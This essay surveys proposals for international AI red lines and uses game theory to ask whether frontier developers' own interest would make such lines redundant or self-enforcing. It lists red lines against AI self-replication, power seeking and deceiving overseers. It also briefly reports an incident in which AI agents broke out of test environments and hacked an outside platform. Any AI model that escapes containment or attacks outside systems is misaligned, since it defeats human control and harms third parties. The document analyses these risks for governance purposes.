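# AI red lines and developers' own interest in avoiding catastrophe

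## What AI red lines are and who would have to keep them

An AI red line prohibits a specific AI behaviour or use, regardless of the benefits. Two standard candidates are an AI system copying itself to other computers without permission and an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Under much AI regulation, by contrast, a regulator weighs a system's risks against its benefits and asks for proportionate safeguards. People who propose red lines generally want the same short set of prohibitions to apply internationally, to every company and state that could cross them.

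### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that brings together leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, produced the first widely cited list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as the Beijing statement, has five entries:

- **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
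- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

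The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid the ability itself, so a system that could do these things would violate them even if it never did. The red line on power seeking forbids only conduct. Deception is on the list largely because examiners can't check whether a system crosses the other red lines if it reliably misleads them.

On 22 September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) while the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign. Its signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to have those lines in operation with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

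More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, up from about 200 and 50 at the launch. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Several signatories work for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Ian Goodfellow is a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, and Jason Clinton is Anthropic's chief information security officer. All three signed as individuals. The Chinese developer Z.ai has signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not.

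Unlike the Beijing scientists, the organisers of the Global Call endorse no particular red line; they offer examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They report that participants in six workshops in the first six months kept identifying the same six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. People who attend such workshops have probably read the same lists beforehand, so this is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it may look. By September 2026 the organisers had become more specific about one danger, and together with a third group they used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

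### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

A use red line forbids something people do with AI. Examples from the organisers of the Global Call include letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and using AI for mass surveillance. A behaviour red line forbids something an AI system does, even if its user asks for it. Unauthorised self-replication is the usual example, and breaking into computer systems is another.

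Surveillance can fall under either a use red line or a behaviour red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an example of each. The use red line prohibits anyone from using an AI system for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. The behaviour red line requires the developer to build a system that will not track the neighbours' movements, even when a user gives it a legitimate household security task that tracking would help with.

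The distinction between uses and behaviours is less clear in practice. The Global Call's organisers list "cyber malicious use" under behaviours, and help with a weapon always involves both a person's request and a system's response. Still, the distinction largely determines who has to comply. Use red lines bind whoever deploys or operates the system, and for nuclear command, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that is very often a state. Behaviour red lines fall mainly on the developer, who decides how to design and train the system.

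Rules on use and rules on behaviour also differ in when they apply. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors explain in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) that rules on use typically work through penalties after a violation, as most laws on human conduct do. Rules on behaviour can also apply beforehand, through licences, design requirements and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for its purpose. Proponents mainly emphasise checks beforehand. Fines are a poor deterrent against an irreversible loss of human control because nobody may be able to enforce them afterwards.

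An international red line would bind both states and companies. States would promise one another to keep the line, and each state would then have to impose it on the companies in its territory, which would not happen automatically. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants expected governments and frontier developers to cite national security, and to pass off superficial human oversight as compliance, on the grounds that beating a rival country matters more.

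Complying also requires knowing where the line is. Russell and co-authors want a red line to be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. Self-replication is fairly easy to measure, because copying is an identifiable event. Advice on weapons is harder, since what counts as real help depends on what the person asking already knows. Power seeking is harder still, because a system that acquires extra computing power to finish a harmless task has, in some sense, increased its power.

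Even if a red line is perfectly defined, a developer might not be able to tell whether its own system stays behind it, so it can sincerely want to respect the line and still cross it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that developers of today's large language models probably could not prove compliance, because the models' inner workings are opaque and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. The proponents conclude that developers should change how they build AI. They draw a comparison with nuclear operators, who have to demonstrate an extremely low probability of failure before switching on a plant, whether or not anyone has yet worked out how to build one that safe.

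### What governments have agreed by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no international agreement of the kind the Global Call demands, and less than four weeks remain before its deadline. Only partial measures exist. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses outright, including public social scoring, but only within the EU. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that join it, but it sets a general requirement that AI be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than listing forbidden behaviours. In 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

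All of these concern uses or general principles. The nearest thing to an international commitment on AI behaviours dates from the Seoul summit of 2024, where 20 technology organisations promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately mitigated it. The promise is voluntary, and each organisation chooses its own thresholds.

Diplomatic interest rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Joris de Mooij reports in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already called for red lines with independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries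 and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The next day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting followed a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

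The United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes a global regime for AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A few days later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The agreement may prove useful when something goes wrong, but it does not prohibit anything.

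The most comprehensive document of the season is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. This overlaps with one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on developing systems that humans cannot immediately terminate, but committing to shutdown mechanisms is weaker than banning the development of systems that lack them. The text sets no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported on it the next day.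 CeSIA criticized the declaration as lacking teeth.

On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. If governments kept to that timetable, they would have a framework about eleven months after the Global Call's deadline for a working agreement, and it would not have to prohibit anything.

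### The enforcement that proponents ask for

Campaigners for AI red lines want them to be enforced. The Beijing statement calls for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Access to world markets would depend on an international audit of each country's rules, so a state that let its developers cross a red line would lose trade. Developers would carry the burden of proof, and multilateral institutions would have enforcement powers.

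The organisers of the Global Call have a similar structure in mind. A treaty would set the same rules for everyone. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and impose severe penalties. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would independently verify compliance. CeSIA's reason, given in its French newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, is that voluntary principles end up abandoned, circumvented or ignored.

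The Global Call's organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. This is a reason to think states could agree on a prohibition, but the organisers are pessimistic about whether companies would then comply. They warn of a "race to the bottom" in which firms move to the least strict jurisdiction and competition rewards speed over safety.

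The shared-interest argument carries the optimism across from agreement to compliance. It holds that developers will keep the red lines because every one of them wants to avoid the catastrophes the lines forbid. If that is right, much of the machinery of licences and inspectors is unnecessary. Testing it means looking at incentives, and four ideas from game theory and economics help:

- A **payoff** is how good an outcome is for a party, counting everything that party cares about, which for a developer may include money, reputation and the survival of humanity.
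- A **best reply** is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the others are doing.
- An **equilibrium** is a combination of choices in which each party's choice is a best reply to the others', so that nobody gains by changing course alone.
- An **external cost** is harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides, as when a developer's model helps a criminal shut down a hospital and the patients bear most of the damage.

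No frontier developer would want an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off, so what purpose does prohibiting them serve?

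## Redundant or self-enforcing: two claims that are often confused

Very little, if the shared-interest argument is right. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. **Aversion.** No developer wants the outcome that the red line guards against.
2. **Knowledge.** Each developer knows which acts lead to that outcome.
3. **Exposure.** Each developer would suffer enough of the loss itself for the prospect to deter it.
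4. **No head start.** No developer gains by crossing the line first, while the others hold back.
5. **Conclusion.** Every developer will therefore keep the line.

People who make this argument usually state the aversion premise and leave the rest implicit. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. He reasoned that if a rogue AGI threatens all of humanity, then "preventing the arrival of such a rogue AGI is in every state's interest". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities, stating that "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI." An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of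 272 specialists, applied the idea to companies, commenting that developers "will want to avoid an AI Three Mile Island", because an accident like the one at the American nuclear plant in 1979 would turn the public and regulators against them.

Reasoning about states may not apply to companies. A government may fear a loss of control while a company on its territory profits from taking the risk. Companies do have reason to fear a backlash, but only from accidents that the public notices and can trace to them. They have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Many of the harms also fall on people outside the company.

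Few of these people would accept the conclusion as it stands. Llerena designs a global regime for enforcing safety measures, and the expert survey includes comments proposing that developers set up a jointly owned insurer and police one another through it. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) comes closer to accepting the conclusion, arguing that binding agreements between the United States and China are probably out of reach for now, but that each country can still reduce the risks for its own security, "regardless of what the other does".

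### The critics' dilemma

Critics reply that writing down a red line changes nothing, whether or not the four premises hold. If all four hold, every developer would have held back anyway. If any premise fails, some developer does better by crossing the line, and so crosses it.

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, applies this reasoning to AI treaties in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He writes that, historically, "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". His main example is climate policy, where governments signed one agreement after another while emissions kept rising. He expects AI to be harder still. Limiting emissions means giving up some income, but a country that limits its AI development may also give up military power, and it can't easily check whether its rivals are doing the same.

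For companies, the exposure and no-head-start premises are likely to fail together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) points out that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry. But that developer keeps the time and money it saves by neglecting safety, while its competitors bear most of the harm from an accident. Each firm therefore takes less care than the firms would collectively like, even if it sincerely wants to avoid the disaster.

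The dilemma has two gaps. One is that a failed premise can be a reason to add penalties rather than to drop the line. A developer that would profit from crossing an unenforced line may not profit if it would lose its licence for doing so. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, starts from much the same observation as Koonin, that "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", and concludes that the world needs a global agreement with verification.

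A red line can also affect what developers do when none of them gains by crossing it first, because a developer's best choice often depends on what it expects the others to do.

### What the two words mean

A rule is **redundant** if everyone would behave the same way without it. A rule is **self-enforcing** if each party does best by keeping it as long as the others do, even without an outside penalty. Universal compliance is then an equilibrium. This describes the parties' incentives once they all keep the rule, not how they would behave if it didn't exist.

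A ban on burning one's own money would be redundant. Hardly anyone wants to burn their money, whether or not other people burn theirs, so the ban would change almost nothing.

The rule of driving on the right, by contrast, is self-enforcing but not redundant. A driver who knows that everyone else keeps right has an excellent reason to do the same, even on a road without police. But keeping left would work just as well if everyone did it, so without a rule or a custom, two drivers meeting on a narrow road would have to guess which side to take. Sweden switched from the left to the right overnight in September 1967. Drivers had the same interest in avoiding collisions before and after, but the new rule changed which side they expected one another to take.

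The two claims are easy to confuse because a redundant rule is normally self-enforcing too. People who would do what it requires anyway have no reason to break it. But a self-enforcing rule need not be redundant, as the Swedish drivers show. Many useful rules are neither. In a shared fishery, each boat gains by exceeding its quota even when the others respect theirs, so the quotas need inspectors and fines.

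The no-head-start premise can support either claim, depending on how one reads it. If it means that no developer gains by crossing the line, whatever the others do, the line is redundant. It could also mean that crossing brings no gain as long as the others hold back. The line is then self-enforcing at most, and the conclusion no longer follows from the four premises, because it also requires developers to expect one another to hold back. Five companies that all fear the same disaster could still all cross the line if each suspected the others of crossing.

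*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example with two states. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. It will then build, despite fearing the result. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

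This leads to different advice from the Carnegie analyst's. A treaty adds little if it requires a safety measure that each country would take regardless of the other. Countries might plausibly do so when a measure protects whoever takes it, such as securing AI models against theft, but they are much less likely to give up a lead that way. If Katzke and Futerman are right about superintelligence, a treaty matters a great deal, because it lets each side check what the other is doing. They think these checks could work even if they were far from perfect, since both sides have so much to lose from a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, but only under certain conditions. Those conditions are more likely to hold if states believe a loss of control would be very harmful.

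### The same critique in international law

International lawyers know this problem well, because states often keep rules that nobody enforces. In *A Theory of Customary International Law*, the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner studied unwritten rules that emerge from what states regularly do, on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and jurisdiction at sea. They found that most of these supposed rules reflect "pure coincidence of interest", meaning that each state was doing what suited it anyway. A navy that leaves enemy fishing boats alone because they aren't worth capturing behaves just like one that obeys a rule protecting them. Goldsmith and Posner attributed the remaining cases to repeated dealings between pairs of states, or to coercion.

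Similarly, a developer that has never released a self-replicating AI system may be respecting a red line, or it may have no customers for such a system.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) extended the critique to written treaties. Other scholars had found that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. Downs and colleagues suspected this was because most treaties require only "modest departures" from what states would have done anyway. They compared the other scholars' reasoning to that of a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in the next district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music.

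To account for how demanding a treaty is, Downs and colleagues measure its *depth*, or how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A redundant treaty has no depth. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

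Their historical cases mostly fit. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, which the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite as a treaty that averted a catastrophe. This sceptical view fits the protocol's early years better than the complete phase-out its members adopted later. Where cooperation deepened, as in world trade, members also strengthened enforcement. The clearest exceptions are the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, such as START, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40% with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say how many warheads the Soviet Union would have kept without a treaty.

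If the critics are right, rivals will agree first on the red lines that require them to give up the least. This seems to be happening. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Neither country wants terrorists to have them. The critique also applies to the companies that promised at the Seoul summit to set their own risk thresholds, because they can choose thresholds they already know how to meet.

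### Breaches that nobody planned

Downs and colleagues were criticising, among others, Abram Chayes, a law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former US Air Force official. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) had denied that observation can settle whether states generally keep their agreements or break them whenever that serves their interests, and they call these views "competing heuristic assumptions". This caution applies to both sides, because nobody observes the world without the treaty. Calling a rule redundant therefore takes just as much guesswork as calling it effective, and Downs and colleagues admit that their own estimates of depth are crude.

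Chayes and Chayes also dispute the critics' picture of how rules get broken, arguing that many breaches involve no calculation of advantage. The text may be ambiguous, a government may lack the capacity to comply, or circumstances may change. They consider punishment the wrong remedy for such cases and think clearer rules, practical help and openness work better. Downs and colleagues accept that ambiguity matters but doubt that it explains the most important breaches. Under the naval treaty of the 1920s, the United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced, differences too large to result from misreading a tonnage limit.

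Unplanned breaches are a more serious possibility for AI than they were for warships, because a navy can weigh its ships but a developer often can't tell whether its own model stays behind a red line. Even a line that everyone keeps may be in the wrong place. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sees a similar problem with limits on self-improving AI: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. Both problems are failures of the knowledge premise, and they can happen even if every developer's interests are perfectly aligned with everyone else's.

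### A test case: humans and the nuclear button

As evidence that rivals can agree on red lines, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the agreement Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Is that agreement redundant, self-enforcing or neither?

Without the agreement, neither government would have been likely to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons. A leader who hands over that decision gives up the greatest power of the office, and a mistaken launch would bring retaliation. Both reasons apply whatever the other country does. The agreement has depth only if it made one of the governments drop a plan or reject an option it would otherwise have pursued, and it is hard to name one. The agreement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Both countries remain free to use AI to detect incoming missiles or suggest targets,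 where speed brings a military advantage that restraint would give up.

The agreement looks redundant today but may not stay that way. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could destroy a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that feared losing its weapons within minutes might want a machine that responds faster than any human, especially if it believed its rival already had one. Each side would then hold back only if it trusted the other to do the same. Trust would be hard to build, because inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival could also reveal how a country's nuclear command works.

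The distinction also affects how much it matters whether the agreement outlasts the president who made it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* questions whether it is still in force under President Trump. If the agreement is redundant, its lapse would make little difference, since neither country was keeping humans in charge because of it. But if each country is relying on the other's word, doubt about whether the other will keep it is itself dangerous.

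The redundant reading fits better for now, which makes the agreement weak evidence that rivals would keep a more expensive promise. Frontier developers face red lines that could cost them a lead over their competitors, and there each part of the shared-interest argument needs a test of its own:

| Part of the argument | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| Aversion | Not wanting a catastrophe is different from refusing to risk one |
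| Knowledge | Developers who disagree about how dangerous AI is |
| Exposure | How large a shared danger must be before rivals slow down; Industries whose interest in survival did not protect them |
| No head start | When holding back is the best reply to a rival who holds back; The argument that careful developers must stay at the frontier |
| The conclusion that developers will keep the line | What developers did when their own safety limits became costly; Developers who ask to be bound by outside rules |
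| The critics' claim that a line is either idle or broken | What a red line adds where interests partly align |
| The argument as a whole | How far developers' own interest can be relied on |

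## When holding back is the best reply to a rival who holds back

Two frontier developers face the same red line. Each can hold back, which means accepting a delay or a cost to stay behind the line, or race, which means going on at full speed despite the added risk. These are the payoffs for one developer, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
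|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the assurance game | 2 |

Both developers would rather hold back together (4 each) than race each other (2 each). Each does worst when it holds back alone, because it bears the cost of restraint and still faces the danger its rival creates. The two games differ only in the payoff for racing alone.

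If a developer gets 5 by racing while its rival holds back, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the best reply to a rival who holds back (5 rather than 4) and to a rival who races (2 rather than 0). So both race and get 2, although both would prefer 4. Reassurance doesn't help, because a developer certain that its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

If the number is 3, they are in an assurance game. The best reply to a rival who holds back is now to hold back (4 beats 3), while the best reply to a rival who races is still to race. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

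The payoff for racing alone could be 3 rather than 5 because the lone racer gains a lead but also exposes itself to the catastrophe. The more of that danger it bears, the less its lead is worth. A red line is self-enforcing only in the assurance game, but it isn't redundant in either game. It would be redundant in the assurance game only if the payoff when both race also fell from 2 to below 0, because a developer would then hold back even if it knew its rival was racing.

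### How confident a developer has to be

A developer in the assurance game has to choose without seeing what its rival will do. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the rival holding back.

- Holding back pays 4 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, which is 4*q* on average.
- Racing pays 3 with probability *q* and 2 otherwise, which is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2.

Holding back is better when 4*q* is more than *q* + 2, so *q* has to be above 2/3.

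The threshold is this high because a developer loses more from misplaced trust than it gains from justified trust. If it holds back while its rival races, it gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. If the rival also holds back, the developer gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. The loss is twice the gain, so the odds that the rival will hold back have to be better than two to one for restraint to be the best reply. In any assurance game, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

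Fear alone can therefore start a race. Suppose each developer is 60% sure that the other will hold back. Both race and get 2, which confirms their suspicions, even though neither was reckless or wanted to win at the other's expense. This can happen even when they trust each other's motives. A developer convinced that its rival prefers joint restraint should still race if it thinks the rival doubts the developer's own restraint, because it should then expect the rival to race.

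Restraint is harder to sustain with more developers. Suppose five companies have these payoffs and a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone. If each of a company's four rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only about 66%. That is just below the threshold, so the company does better by racing, even though it thinks each rival is very likely to hold back.

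### When a lead is worth the danger

The table offers two choices, but a real developer can cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race of this kind. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

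A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* equally placed teams, that is one case in *n*, so the loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that formula gives more than 1.

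With two teams, *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

In the two-team case with an enmity of 1, a team's best reply to a rival that takes full precautions is a safety level of about 0.82. The rival's best reply to that is about 0.70, the next is 0.62, and so on down to 0.5. At that level each team expects a payoff of 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both had taken full precautions. The game is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the assurance game, because a team cuts corners even when it is sure that its rival won't.

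*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. The country that builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, less than half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

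Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two equilibria as the assurance game.

Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of coming first. Accelerating alone then gains a country 2, before subtracting the shared cost. If the shared cost is 1, both countries race. If it is 3, each holds back when it is more than 2/3 confident that the other will, as in the table above. If it is 10, anything above 20% confidence is enough.

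This result depends heavily on the assumption that the full cost *c* arrives as soon as one country accelerates. Once its rival is racing, a country can't make anyone safer by holding back, so it might as well race too. If a second racer added to the danger, holding back alone would look better. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and that governments decide how fast their companies go. The assumption about governments fits American developers poorly, because they compete with one another as well as with China.

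In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn some return from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each country can threaten to race in every later round if the other races once. This threat can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and that joint restraint brings higher returns before AGI than a joint race. But AGI ends the game, so neither country can punish the other for racing in the last round. The threat is weakest when AGI is close, which is when a red line would matter most.

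### When the danger outweighs the lead

Advocates of a race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow. A nuclear-armed rival that shared this belief would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's military would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a handful of people would have the same advantage over the rest of their country, which would threaten the democracy the race was meant to defend.

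Winning the race is then not much better than losing it. In their illustrative payoffs, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar game in three steps. They start from the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to advocates of racing. In that game, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

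1. They lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, because it makes several different catastrophes more likely and leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma.
2. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not let a country dominate the others. Rivals could steal the leading model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the data centres.
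3. They raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can reduce the dangers further. This produces an assurance game.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. After the second, racing alone and joint restraint are both worth 3, so a country loses nothing by racing against a restrained rival and gains by racing against any other. It would need to be completely certain that its rival would hold back just to be indifferent. Restraint becomes attractive because of the extra value of cooperation, which in their account includes joint safety research, shared standards, and ways of verifying and enforcing agreements. Two countries that stopped racing without building any of this would arguably still be at 3. So the argument supports negotiating an agreement better than it supports the claim that developers would keep a red line unprompted.

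| | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game in the first table | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final step | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

These percentages aren't forecasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on anything about their payoffs except the order, and the order determines only which game the countries are playing. How much trust the countries need depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

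*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the payoffs depend on the probability of doom. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. Whoever builds it either keeps control and wins, or loses control and dooms everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than joint restraint whenever the probability of doom is above 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The essay concludes that an agreement not to build is feasible even when the risk is quite modest.

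Restraint can be feasible and still hard to reach, though. At a risk of exactly 10%, a country would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before it did the same. At 20%, it would still have to be about 44% confident, if losing the race is as bad as winning is good. The essay is right that a greater fear of losing can't turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does raise the confidence needed. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the 44% becomes 62%. Political speeches about how terrible a rival's victory would be can therefore make a race more likely without changing anyone's view of the danger.

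Some analysts still think racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper by a technology consultant, argues that coordination on AI is harder than it was on nuclear weapons. His evidence includes the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons governance. The example shows how fast enemies arm when a weapon hurts mainly the other side. It is weak evidence about a technology that might destroy whoever builds it, which is the case where the two games differ.

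Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, allows for both views. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of striking first all make matters worse. Cooperation can become possible once he adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

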